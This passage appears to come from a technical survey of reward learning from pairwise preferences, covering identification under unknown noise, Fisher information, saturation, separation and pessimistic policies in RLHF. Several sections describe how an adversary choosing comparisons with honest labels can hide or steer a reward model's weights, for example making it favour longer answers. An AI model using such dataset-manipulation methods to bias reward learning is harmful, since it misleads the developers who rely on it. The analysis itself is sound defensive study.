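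### An unknown link

Noise restores the missing information only if the developer knows how the noise depends on the gap. *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (Manski, 1975) introduced an estimator that does not require this knowledge, and econometricians have studied estimation without it ever since. In the preference setting, the labeller chooses the first response when $z^\top\theta^* + u \ge 0$, where $u$ is a random error with median zero for every $z$. The distribution of $u$ is otherwise unknown and may change from pair to pair.

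Under these assumptions, a majority prefers the first response exactly when the gap is positive. The size of the majority is no help, because 95 percent agreement could come from a large gap or from a small error. Unlimited noisy labels therefore leave the same cone as noiseless ones. The maximum score estimator picks a direction that agrees with as many labels as possible, by maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (2a_i - 1)\,\mathrm{sgn}(z_i^\top\theta).$$

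Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, state that the data can rule out a wrong direction $b$ only if the feature differences $z$ fall, with positive probability, where $z^\top b$ and $z^\top\theta^*$ have different signs. This region is a thin wedge when $b$ is close to $\theta^*$, so to rule out every wrong direction near $\theta^*$, the differences must fall in each such wedge with positive probability.

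*Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) gives two conditions that together guarantee this and identify $\theta^*$ up to scale. The first is the span condition. The second is that at least one feature with a nonzero weight has a positive density over the whole real line, whatever values the other features take. If length differences varied in this way, labellers' choices would visibly switch at $k = 2$.

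Neither finite datasets nor features confined to a bounded range satisfy the second condition. The condition is stronger than necessary, since values of $k$ spread continuously from 1.5 to 2.5 would also locate the switch. But Manski shows that identification fails when the differences are bounded and the gaps stay away from zero. Suppose every difference has length at most $R$ and every gap has size at least $\delta$. Moving the parameter by less than $\delta/R$ changes every gap by less than $\delta$, so no gap changes sign and the labels look the same. An adversary who removes near-ties creates this situation. With $k = -1, 1$ and $3$, the longest difference has length $\sqrt{10}$ and the smallest gap has size 1, so every parameter within about 0.32 of $(2,-1)$ fits the labels.

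*Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors* (Komarova, 2009) describes the weights that remain possible when the set of differences is finite. Once a convention sets one weight to 1, the identified set is a convex polyhedron, and each other weight has an interval of possible values. One of the paper's examples has 88 distinct feature combinations and true weights of 1.25 and $-0.5$. Even if we know exactly which probabilities are at least one half, the first weight can be anywhere from 1 to 1.6 and the second anywhere from $-0.6$ to about $-0.43$.

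The labels still predict some comparisons that nobody made. If we order each compared pair so that the preferred response comes first, the labels determine the winner for a new difference $z$ exactly when $z$ or $-z$ is a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights, of the resulting differences. Such a sum of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ can equal $(1,0.5)$, but not $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, so the labels do not show whether labellers prefer the longer of two equally accurate responses.

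An exact tie would determine the direction, but maximum score handles ties badly. If the dataset also contains $k = 2$, its labels split evenly in the limit, which implies an exchange rate of exactly 2. In any finite sample, the split is usually slightly uneven. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2026) shows that the estimator can then return a random region, however large the sample. Here it would place the exchange rate between 1 and 2 about half the time and between 2 and 3 the other half. The paper proposes keeping only the parameter values that appear in more than half of the estimator's limiting distribution. The true rate, 2, always appears because it is an endpoint of both ranges, while any other value appears at most half the time.

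### One unknown link for every pair

If all comparisons share a single increasing link, even an unknown one, a higher label probability means a larger gap. The label probabilities then rank the gaps as well as giving their signs, and Komarova shows how these rankings add inequalities that narrow the identified set. In the example, labellers prefer the first response with probability 0.95 when $z = (1,-1)$ and 0.73 when $z = (1,1)$. The first gap must be larger, and the two values of $z$ differ only in length, so labellers must dislike length.

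Adding $k = 3$ determines the direction. The probability at $k = 3$ is 0.27, so swapping the responses gives 0.73, the same as for $k = 1$. The two gaps must therefore have equal size and opposite signs, which makes the length weight exactly minus half the accuracy weight. The direction is determined here because the two gaps happen to match in size, and most finite sets would leave a range of possible directions. The table gives the possible length weights under each assumption, with the accuracy weight set to 2 and the true length weight equal to $-1$.

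| Values of $k$ compared | Noiseless labels, or errors known only to have median zero | One unknown increasing link | Known logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1, 1, 1.9, 2.1, 3$ | $-1.05$ to $-0.95$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1, 1, 3$ | $-2$ to $-0.67$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1, 1$ | $-2$ to $2$ | $-2$ to $0$ | $-1$ |

Only the known logistic link also reveals that the accuracy weight is 2.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the shared-link assumption to training language models. The target is the policy with the highest expected reward among those within a fixed divergence, or statistical distance, of the reference policy. Losing the scale of the reward doesn't change this target, because the divergence limit determines how far the policy can move from the reference, whatever positive number the reward is multiplied by.

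Kallus relies on sets of three responses to one prompt to find the reward up to scale, because reward gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If some increasing function $m$ converted one candidate reward's gaps into another's, $m$ would have to satisfy $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$. If the sampling distribution contains suitable triples for every gap $u$ in the candidate's range and every sufficiently small $v$, the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are multiplications by a constant. No finite list of comparisons meets this condition, nor does a distribution with the near-ties removed, because it has no small $v$. Either may still narrow the reward down considerably.

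For each candidate policy, one of Kallus's methods finds the increasing link function that best fits the labels. It then selects the policy with the highest resulting likelihood.

### Attention and default responses

Maximum score tolerates noise that varies between pairs, provided that an even split always means equal rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens when it doesn't. A labeller may not make the effort to find a subtle error in a fluent answer, in which case the votes split evenly even though the answers differ greatly in quality. In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring the first response are

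$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap that the labeller would see after full consideration. The multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ is the attention that the pair receives. The default $\eta$ is a pull towards one response for other reasons, such as its position or format. Both may differ from pair to pair.

Xing's Proposition 3 shows that the labels then provide no information about the rewards. For any rewards and any attention levels, the model reproduces every label probability if each pair's default is set to $\eta = \ell - \beta\Delta$. For instance, the parameter $(-1,2)$ gives a gap of $-3$ on the pair with $z = (1,-1)$, where the observed log-odds are 3. An attention level of 1 and a default of 6 towards the first response give the same log-odds. More labels make the estimate of $\ell$ more precise but do not separate its parts. Using a larger reward model does not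 remove the ambiguity. A prior could be used to select among the explanations, but the data would never correct that selection.

If attention can vary across pairs, ruling out defaults recovers only the signs of the gaps, so the identified set is the same cone that noiseless labels would leave. For example, suppose the true log-odds on $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are 1 and 3. The parameter $(2,1)$ gives gaps of 3 and 1, which fit exactly if the attention levels are $1/3$ and 3. If attention is the same for every pair, it only multiplies $\theta^*$ by a constant.

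Some defaults cannot be detected from the labels. Suppose attention is constant and the default is a weighted sum of the feature differences, $\eta = c^\top z$. The log-odds are then $z^\top(\beta\theta^* + c)$, which is still a Bradley–Terry model, but with the wrong parameter. For example, suppose labellers dislike length on reflection but favour longer answers by default, with $\theta^* = (2,-1)$, $\beta = 1$ and $c = (0,1.5)$. The learner would then estimate $(2, 0.5)$.

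Less regular patterns can be detected. If a single reward explains the labels, the log-odds around any cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, must sum to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2 percent of their weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average, and it reached 4.2 percent in fewer than one in a hundred simulations. This is good evidence against a single reward behind the pooled votes, but weak evidence for inattention, because pooling different users and prompts can also create cycles, as Xing notes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data can rank two items in the wrong order.

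Separating attention from reward requires either another kind of measurement or a restriction on how attention varies. Xing suggests measuring response times, and uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate that response times and gaze can carry information that choices do not.

### Noise that depends on the response

People may agree about the value of one response and disagree widely about another. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. Each judgement draws the two rewards independently from normal distributions, so

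$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves this probability unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every mean. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the scale problem by fixing the size of the noise, but here the noise is part of what the developer wants to learn. With few responses, fixing the shift and scale is not enough to identify the remaining parameters. Three responses have three means and three standard deviations, so fixing the shift and scale leaves four unknowns, but comparing all three pairs gives only three probabilities.

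Fang and colleagues resolve this with anchor questions, which concern one response at a time. Each asks whether the response's reward reaches a fixed threshold, and two different thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ are enough. If $q_k$ is the probability of a yes for threshold $\tau_k$, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(q_k) = \frac{r - \tau_k}{s}, \qquad k = 1, 2.$$

These are two equations in two unknowns. Writing $a_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the solution is

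$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{a_1 - a_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,a_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84 percent of judgements put a response above 0 and 50 percent put it above 1, then $a_1 \approx 1$ and $a_2 = 0$, so the response's mean and standard deviation are both about 1. If the first figure is 69 percent instead, $a_1$ is about 0.5, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation doubles to about 2.

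The anchors identify both quantities without any comparisons, so in this model the pairwise labels only improve precision. This result assumes that the normal distribution is correct and that the same thresholds apply to every judgement. Existing preference datasets seldom contain anchors, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. Their method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets where annotators disagreed. However, when anchors are generated this way, the scale comes from the scoring model, and anyone who can influence that model can change the scale.

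## How much information a finite set of comparisons carries

If the link is known and the feature differences span the space, unlimited honest labels would determine $\theta^*$. But two finite datasets of the same size can both meet the span condition and still differ by a factor of thousands in how precisely they let us estimate some combination of weights. An adversary who chooses the comparisons but not the labels can therefore produce a dataset that passes the span check yet contains almost no evidence about a particular feature.

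### The information matrix

Differentiating the gradient of the log-likelihood once more and changing the sign gives

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = -\nabla^2\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(z_i^\top\theta)\, z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big).$$

This is the information matrix. The labels have dropped out, so anyone can compute it for a guessed $\theta$ before collecting any.

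It also gives the size of the estimation error. A label has variance $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is $\sigma'$, so at $\theta^*$ the gradient has mean zero and covariance $\mathcal{I}(\theta^*)$. Close to $\theta^*$ the gradient is nearly linear with slope $-\mathcal{I}(\theta^*)$, so it vanishes at about

$$\hat\theta \approx \theta^* + \mathcal{I}(\theta^*)^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(a_i - \sigma(z_i^\top\theta^*)\big) z_i.$$

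The covariance of the fit is then roughly $\mathcal{I}^{-1}\mathcal{I}\,\mathcal{I}^{-1} = \mathcal{I}^{-1}$, and the standard error of a combination of weights $v^\top\hat\theta$ is $\sqrt{v^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}v}$. Among vectors $v$ of length 1, the standard error is largest for the eigenvector of $\mathcal{I}$ with the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$, where it equals $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. The span condition guarantees only that $\lambda_{\min}$ is above zero.

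In the running example, $\theta^* = (2,-1)$ and the dataset has 100 comparisons with $z = (1,1)$ and 100 with $z = (1,-1)$. The gaps are 1 and 3, where $\sigma'$ is 0.197 and 0.045. The Fisher information matrix has an eigenvalue of 39.3 in the direction $(1,1)$ and 9.0 in the direction $(1,-1)$, which gives standard errors of 0.16 and 0.33 in those directions and 0.26 for each weight alone. The second direction is harder to measure because labellers nearly always agree on the $(1,-1)$ comparisons. Making the two standard errors equal would take more than four times as many of those comparisons.

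The sum treats labels as independent, but they are not independent when a labeller ranks several responses at once and the developer splits the ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the pairs as if they were independent still converges to $\theta^*$, but less efficiently than fitting the whole ranking. In their simulations with rankings of 4 and 9 responses, the loss of efficiency was larger for 9. When all $K$ responses have equal rewards, a ranking carries as much information as $2(K - H_K)$ independent comparisons, where $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. A ranking of 9 responses produces 36 pairs but carries only as much information as about 12 independent comparisons.

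### An error bound measured on the compared pairs

The formula $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$ describes large samples. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for any sample size, assuming that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and that $\theta^*$ and the fitted parameter have length at most $B$. Let $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$, which is the matrix $M$ from the span check divided by $n$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

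$$\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert_\Sigma \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. (Their lemma prints $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof uses $2LB$, since two feature vectors of length $L$ can differ by $2L$.)

The norm on the left is $\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$, the root mean square of $z_i^\top v$ over the dataset, so the bound limits the typical error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. Dividing the bound by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ gives a bound on the error in the parameter itself. With equal numbers of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ comparisons, the two bounds are the same because $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. If the second difference is $(1,1.1)$ instead, the division makes the bound 29 times weaker.

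When $\Sigma$ is not invertible, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity to it and a term $\lambda B^2$ under the square root. In a direction that the data do not cover, the result only bounds the error by a constant times $B$, which already follows from the length limit.

The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in its gradient. No gap exceeds $2LB$, so $\sigma'$ is at least $\gamma = \sigma'(2LB)$, and the average loss has curvature at least $\gamma\Sigma$. The loss at the fitted parameter is no higher than at $\theta^*$, so the gradient at $\theta^*$ must be large enough to offset this curvature. That gradient is an average of $n$ independent errors with mean zero, and its size is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Dividing by the curvature gives the bound.

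Thus $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the reward limit. It is about 150 if gaps can reach 5, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The number of labels needed for a given error grows with the square of $1/\gamma$.

Part of this growth comes from the method of proof. The proof uses only the fact that each label's error is at most 1, but nearly certain labels also have variance close to zero. If every gap were $2LB$, the information matrix would be $n\gamma\Sigma$, and the number of labels needed would grow like $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/\gamma^2$. The bound also applies the worst possible $\sigma'$ to every comparison, although most datasets contain many moderate gaps. The remaining factor of $1/\gamma$ does not come from the method of proof, and an adversary who picks the comparisons can make most of them close to the worst case.

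### Two ways to span the space and learn little

Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons with $z = (1,1)$ and 100 with $z = (1,1.1)$. The two vectors span the plane, but they differ by only 0.1 units of length, so the fitted length weight is ten times the difference between the two fitted gaps. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.22, which gives the length weight a standard error of 3.2, while its true value is $-1$. The smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is 0.048, compared with 9.0 if the second vector is $(1,-1)$. The original dataset would need about 190 times as many comparisons to match that precision in the worst direction.

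For two differences of equal length and equal $\sigma'$, the smallest eigenvalue is proportional to $1 - \cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. When the angle is small, halving it quadruples the number of labels needed. A developer who pairs responses of nearly equal length will produce this kind of dataset even without an adversary.

Under saturation, the differences can point in well-separated directions, but every gap is so large that labellers almost always agree. The table shows how a comparison with a fixed $z$ changes as its gap grows.

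| Reward gap | Probability that labellers prefer the first response | $\sigma'$ | Comparisons equal in information to 100 at gap 0 | Chance that 20 labels all favour the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 | one in a million |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 127 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 553 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 3,760 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 551,000 | 0.999 |

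An adversary who wants to hide how labellers feel about length could pair each response with one that is three units less accurate. The differences might be $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which are 37 degrees apart. The gaps are 5 and 7, so labellers choose the more accurate response more than 99 percent of the time, whichever response is longer. With 100 labels on each comparison, the formula gives the length weight a standard error of 1.8. The dataset would still score very highly on agreement between annotators, a common measure of quality.

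### Separation

Saturated comparisons often produce no finite estimate. Suppose 20 comparisons share a difference $z$ with a true gap of 5, and every other difference in the dataset is orthogonal to $z$. With probability 0.87, all 20 labels favour the first response and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap diverges to infinity, which is the separation described earlier. The large-sample formula does not reflect this and gives the gap a standard error of 2.7.

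A single label for the other response would make the fit finite. A developer needs about 450 labels at a gap of 5, and about 66,000 at a gap of 10, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. In the dataset with differences $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, at least one of the two sets of 100 labels is unanimous 96 percent of the time.

With the usual penalty on large parameters, the size of the fitted gap depends on the strength of the penalty. If $z$ has length 1 and the penalty is $\frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the same 20 unanimous labels give a fitted gap of 2.1 when $c = 1$, 3.9 when $c = 0.1$ and 5.8 when $c = 0.01$. Zhu and colleagues avoid infinite fits by requiring $\lVert\theta\rVert \le B$. On separated data, their fitted parameter reaches that limit, so $B$ determines its size rather than the labels.

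Separation is certain when the differences are linearly independent, because some $v$ then satisfies $s_i z_i^\top v = 1$ for every $i$, whatever the labels are. Linear independence is possible when there are at least as many features as comparisons. The final layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so a linear reward model built on it can perfectly fit any 4,096 comparisons whose differences are linearly independent.

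Separation also lets an adversary steer the learner with honest labels, even though the link is logistic and the comparisons identify $\theta^*$. With noiseless labels, the differences $(1.9,1.2)$ and $(2.1,0.8)$ led the learner to reward length. Multiplying both differences by four raises the reward gaps to 10.4 and 13.6. If labellers then judge each pair 1,000 times, all 2,000 labels will favour the first response with 97 percent probability. When they do, setting the gradient of the penalised likelihood to zero shows that the fit is a sum of the two differences with positive weights. Both differences have a positive length entry, so the fitted reward favours length for any strength of penalty. Unlimited labels would eventually correct the fit, but it takes about 30,000 labels per pair on average before one favours the second response. The adversary also has to find real responses that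 differ this much.

### Mild preferences and large margins

Two recent papers seem to give opposite advice about which comparisons are best. Drago and colleagues define the index of a set of comparisons as

$$V = \min\, p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that labellers prefer the first response and the minimum is over the comparisons in the set. In the Bradley–Terry model this is $\sigma'$ at the largest gap, so it is at most $1/4$. They study sets that link the items in a chain, and prove that the number of labels needed to find every reward to within $\varepsilon$ grows no faster than $1/(\varepsilon^2V^2)$, apart from factors for the size of the problem. The reason is that an error of $\eta$ in an estimated probability becomes an error of up to about $\eta/V$ in the gap.

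The best chain lists the items in order of reward and compares each with the next. For rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6, every gap is 2 and the index is 0.105. If the chain runs 0, 6, 2, 4, the largest gap is 6 and the index falls to 0.0025. The bound then allows for about 1,800 times as many labels. Like the bound of Zhu and colleagues, it ignores the small variance of nearly certain labels, and 43 times as many is a better estimate for the largest gap. By either figure, mild preferences are more useful. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suggest that it may be a drawback of the Bradley–Terry model.

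Pukdee and colleagues, by contrast, find that large margins help, where a margin is the size of a reward gap. They measure accuracy as the share of test pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. If the true reward belongs to the class being fitted, then with high probability

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\text{true gap}| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,\mathcal{C}_n}{k^2\lambda}\right].$$

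Here $\lambda$ is the connectivity degree, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter on the test pairs. $D$ is a constant, and $\mathcal{C}_n$ depends on how rich the reward class is and shrinks as $n$ grows. The learner orders a pair correctly if the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. The first term is the share of test pairs with a true gap of at least $k$, and the second bounds the share with an error larger than $k$.

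In an experiment on the role of margins, small neural networks learned from comparisons among 16 items. In one version, another network generated the true rewards. The other version kept those rewards in the same order but spaced them evenly, which made the smallest gap larger. Accuracy was much higher with the evenly spaced rewards when data were scarce, but the advantage shrank as the data grew.

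These experiments could hardly have revealed saturation, because all rewards lay between $-1$ and $1$, so no gap exceeded 2 and $\sigma'$ never fell below 0.105. The theorem accounts for saturation through a factor of $1/\sigma'(2B)$ in $\mathcal{C}_n$ when rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$. Another experiment multiplied all the rewards by a constant. A larger constant raised the margins but lowered the connectivity, because the sampling method draws winning responses more often the higher their reward, and with large rewards the same few responses keep winning. Choosing better losing responses to pair with the winners improved accuracy only when the constant was large. When it was small, the small margins limited accuracy and better connectivity did not help.

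The two papers' advice is compatible because they hold different things fixed. Drago and colleagues hold the labellers' rewards fixed, vary the pairs, and want to recover the size of every reward. Pukdee and colleagues want to recover only the order on a test set, so they compare different reward functions that share the same order. Their margins concern the test pairs, while the gaps in the index concern the pairs that labellers judge. A developer can't choose how strongly labellers feel, and Pukdee and colleagues say it is unclear how to increase margins in practice. But a developer can follow both papers' advice by collecting labels on pairs between which labellers have only a mild preference, then using the resulting reward model on pairs with large gaps.

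Even for a single pair, a gap that is easier to measure precisely can make it harder to tell which response is better. With 20 labels, a gap of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.45, and a gap of 2 has a standard error of 0.69. The smaller gap is measured more precisely, but it is less than half a standard error from zero, so the labels barely show which response is better. The larger gap is almost three standard errors from zero.

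### When a difference can be rescaled

In the problem that Drago and colleagues study, every entry of $z$ is $-1$, 0 or 1, so nobody can stretch a difference. With continuous features one sometimes can, and a gap of 0 is then no longer the best choice. Let $z = tw$ for a fixed direction $w$ with $w^\top\theta^* \ne 0$, and write $u = t\,w^\top\theta^*$ for the gap. The information that one comparison carries about $w^\top\theta$ is

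$$t^2\,\sigma'(u) = \frac{u^2\,\sigma'(u)}{(w^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

At $t = 0$ the two responses have identical features and the label carries no information. As $t$ grows, $u^2$ rises at first faster than $\sigma'(u)$ falls. Since $\sigma''(u)/\sigma'(u) = 1 - 2\sigma(u) = -\tanh(u/2)$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u\tanh(u/2) = 2,$$

whose positive solution is $u \approx 2.40$. At this gap labellers prefer the better response about 92 percent of the time.

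In the example, a comparison with $z = (1,1)$ has a gap of 1, and stretching it to $(2.4,2.4)$ gives 2.2 times as much information about the sum of the weights. A comparison with $z = (1,-1)$ has a gap of 3, which is past the peak at about 2.4, so shrinking it to $(0.8,-0.8)$ gives 8 percent more information about the difference of the weights. In either direction, a gap of 5 gives 38 percent of the maximum information, and a gap of 10 gives 1 percent.

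Information has no such limit in a direction orthogonal to $\theta^*$. The difference $(k,2k)$ has a gap of 0 for every $k$, so $\sigma'$ stays at 0.25 and the information grows as $k^2$. The most informative ties are therefore between responses that differ greatly but whose advantages cancel out. A tie between near-copies carries almost no information. Choosing a whole set of comparisons this way is a problem in experimental design and requires a preliminary estimate of $\theta^*$.

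### Adding honest comparisons

One more honestly labelled comparison adds $\sigma'(z^\top\theta)\,zz^\top$ to the information matrix. For any vector $v$, this raises $v^\top\mathcal{I}(\theta)v$ by $\sigma'(z^\top\theta)(z^\top v)^2$, which is never negative. So at a given $\theta$, extra comparisons can't reduce the information in any direction or increase the large-sample standard error of any reward gap. However, information computed at the fitted parameter can fall, because new labels may move the fit to where the gaps are larger. Extra comparisons also can't create separation in a dataset that had a finite fit, because each new label only adds a condition that a separating direction must meet.

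Even so, extra comparisons can weaken a theorem's guarantee. The connectivity degree $\lambda$ of Pukdee and colleagues is an average over comparisons. Doubling a dataset by adding comparisons orthogonal to its weakest direction therefore halves $\lambda$, although the information in that direction stays the same. For linear rewards, their bound on the mean squared error of the gaps is proportional to $1/(\lambda\sqrt n)$, so it rises by 41 percent even though the new comparisons only add evidence.

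Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, study a harder version of this problem. Each of $n$ items has its own score, and each pair of items enters the comparison set at random with probability $p$. An adversary sees the resulting set and adds any other pairs it likes. Labellers then judge every pair in the set $L$ times, and all the labels are honest. The goal is to identify exactly the $K$ items with the highest scores.

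This requires every score to be accurate, since one bad estimate can put an item on the wrong side of the cut-off. When pairs are chosen purely at random, ordinary maximum likelihood succeeds with close to the fewest comparisons possible. The standard proof removes one item's comparisons at a time and checks how much the fit changes. It assumes that the pairs are independent and that the items have similar numbers of opponents, and the adversary can violate both conditions. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2022 analysis by Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo covers arbitrary sets of pairs, but applied to random selection it can require $n$ times as many comparisons as necessary.

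Their own theorem is much tighter, but its bound also gets worse when an adversary adds comparisons unevenly. The number of labels it requires per pair grows with the fourth power of the largest number of opponents any item has. Suppose 1,000 items are paired at random, with an average of 20 opponents each and about 35 for the best-connected item, and the adversary then adds every comparison among 200 of them. Those 200 now have more than 200 opponents each, about six times the old maximum, while the worst-connected items outside the group gain none. The required number of labels per pair rises roughly a thousandfold, even though every fitted gap is at least as precise as before by the large-sample formula. Yang and colleagues cite the relevant fact about graphs, Rayleigh's monotonicity law, but they state the inequality backwards in their lemma.

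Their solution gives each compared pair a weight between 0 and 1 in the likelihood. An algorithm chooses the weights without using the labels. It maximizes the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted comparison graph's Laplacian while keeping each item's total weight at or below $2np$, about twice the number of opponents the item would get by chance. Giving weight 1 to the randomly selected pairs and 0 to the adversary's pairs would satisfy these limits with high probability, so a good solution exists even though nobody knows which pairs the adversary added. The weighted fit then finds the top $K$ items with the fewest comparisons possible, up to a factor of $\log^2 n$. This guarantee is about the same as the random comparisons alone would have given.

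No one has yet shown whether the ordinary unweighted fit can fail against this adversary. Yang and colleagues show that the fit succeeds in one uneven case, where items fall into clusters and pairs within a cluster are more likely to be compared. They note that extra honest data can make standard methods fail badly in some other statistical problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix.

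Everything so far assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If it is wrong, extra honest comparisons can change the scores that the fit converges to. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels the fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch) between the true and fitted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.73. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fit gives the three items equal scores. An adversary who adds enough comparisons of A with B and of B with C puts A first and C last. Adding comparisons of a different two pairs could put B or C first instead.

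## Good decisions when the parameter is not identified

A developer needs a reward model that picks good responses, and rarely needs $\theta^*$ itself. Many wrong parameters lead to the same choices as $\theta^*$, so a dataset that fails the span condition can still be good enough. Similarly, an adversary who chooses comparisons that leave a direction unidentified does damage only if the deployed model faces choices that depend on that direction.

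### When ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. Let $f$ map each reward function to the data it would produce with unlimited samples, and let $g$ map it to the result the developer wants, such as the best response to each prompt. The ambiguity is harmless when

$$f(r) = f(r') \;\Rightarrow\; g(r) = g(r') \quad \text{for all } r, r'.$$

In words, any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish must lead to the same result. For preference labels, $f$ gives the label probabilities on the compared pairs, so we check the rewards in the identified set.

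Suppose again that every comparison has $z$ proportional to $(1,1)$, so the labels determine only that the accuracy and length weights sum to 1. One deployed assistant chooses between a brief answer and a fuller one that is two units more accurate and two units longer. Every parameter in the identified set gives the fuller answer an advantage of 2, so the assistant chooses correctly whichever one the learner ends at. Another assistant chooses between two equally accurate answers, one of which is two units longer. The longer answer's advantage is twice the length weight, which is $-2$ under the true parameter $(2,-1)$ but 1 under $(0.5,0.5)$ and 4 under $(-1,2)$. A learner that penalises large parameters ends at $(0.5,0.5)$, so this assistant wrongly picks the longer answer every time.

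Some tasks can be done with more ambiguity about $\theta^*$ than others. Doubling $\theta$ does not change which response is best, but it does change the policy that RLHF produces, because that policy depends on $e^{r/\beta}$. Noiseless labels do not determine the scale of $\theta^*$, so they may be enough to pick the best response without determining the RLHF policy for a given $\beta$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar point about learning from demonstrations. A wrong account of someone's motives does not matter when the goal is to imitate them, as long as it helps the imitation, but it matters a great deal when the goal is to find out what they want.

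Linear algebra can test whether the comparisons are enough to pick the best response. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, call a problem consistent if every difference between two candidate responses to the same prompt lies in the span of the compared differences. They prove that if a problem is not consistent, some other parameter $\theta'$ produces the same labels but makes a different response best, and no algorithm's expected loss can go to zero under both parameters.

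This impossibility result applies only if $\theta'$ is a real possibility, and $\theta'$ may have to be large. Suppose a deployed pair has $z = (1, 0.9)$, which is just outside the span of $(1,1)$. If the accuracy weight is $a$, the length weight is $1-a$ and the gap is $0.9 + 0.1a$. The gap is negative only if $a$ is below $-9$. A developer who knows that neither weight exceeds 5 in size can therefore safely prefer the first response, even though the labels do not determine either weight.

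When the problem is consistent, Chen and Tan's algorithm writes the gap for each candidate pair as a weighted sum of the gaps for compared pairs, choosing weights that keep the variance of the estimate low. The learner picks the wrong response only if the estimation error exceeds the gap between the best response and another response. The probability of this falls exponentially as the dataset grows, and so does the expected loss, at a rate that depends on the gaps and the coverage.

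### Pessimism

A dataset can also be consistent but cover one direction so thinly that a few unlucky labels decide the outcome. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses and prove that a greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every $n > 1$. On the same problem, the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

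A smaller example shows how a greedy policy can fail in this way. Suppose the dataset has $m$ comparisons with $z = (1,1)$ and a single comparison with $z = (0,1)$, where the responses are equally accurate and one is longer. With $\theta^* = (2,-1)$, the labeller prefers the longer response with probability 0.27. If the labeller does prefer it, the likelihood keeps rising as the length weight grows and the accuracy weight falls to compensate. Even under the tightest norm bound that still allows $\theta^*$, $\lVert\theta\rVert \le \sqrt5$, the fit is near $(-1,2)$ when $m$ is large. The table shows three responses that the deployed model might choose from. The last column is explained below.

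| Response | Features (accuracy, length) | True reward | Fitted reward after the unlucky label | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuller | $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Padded | $(0,1)$ | $-1$ | 2 | 1 |

After the unlucky label, which has probability 0.27, the greedy policy picks the padded response and loses 2 compared with the fuller one. The expected loss is therefore about 0.54, and collecting more $(1,1)$ comparisons does not reduce it.

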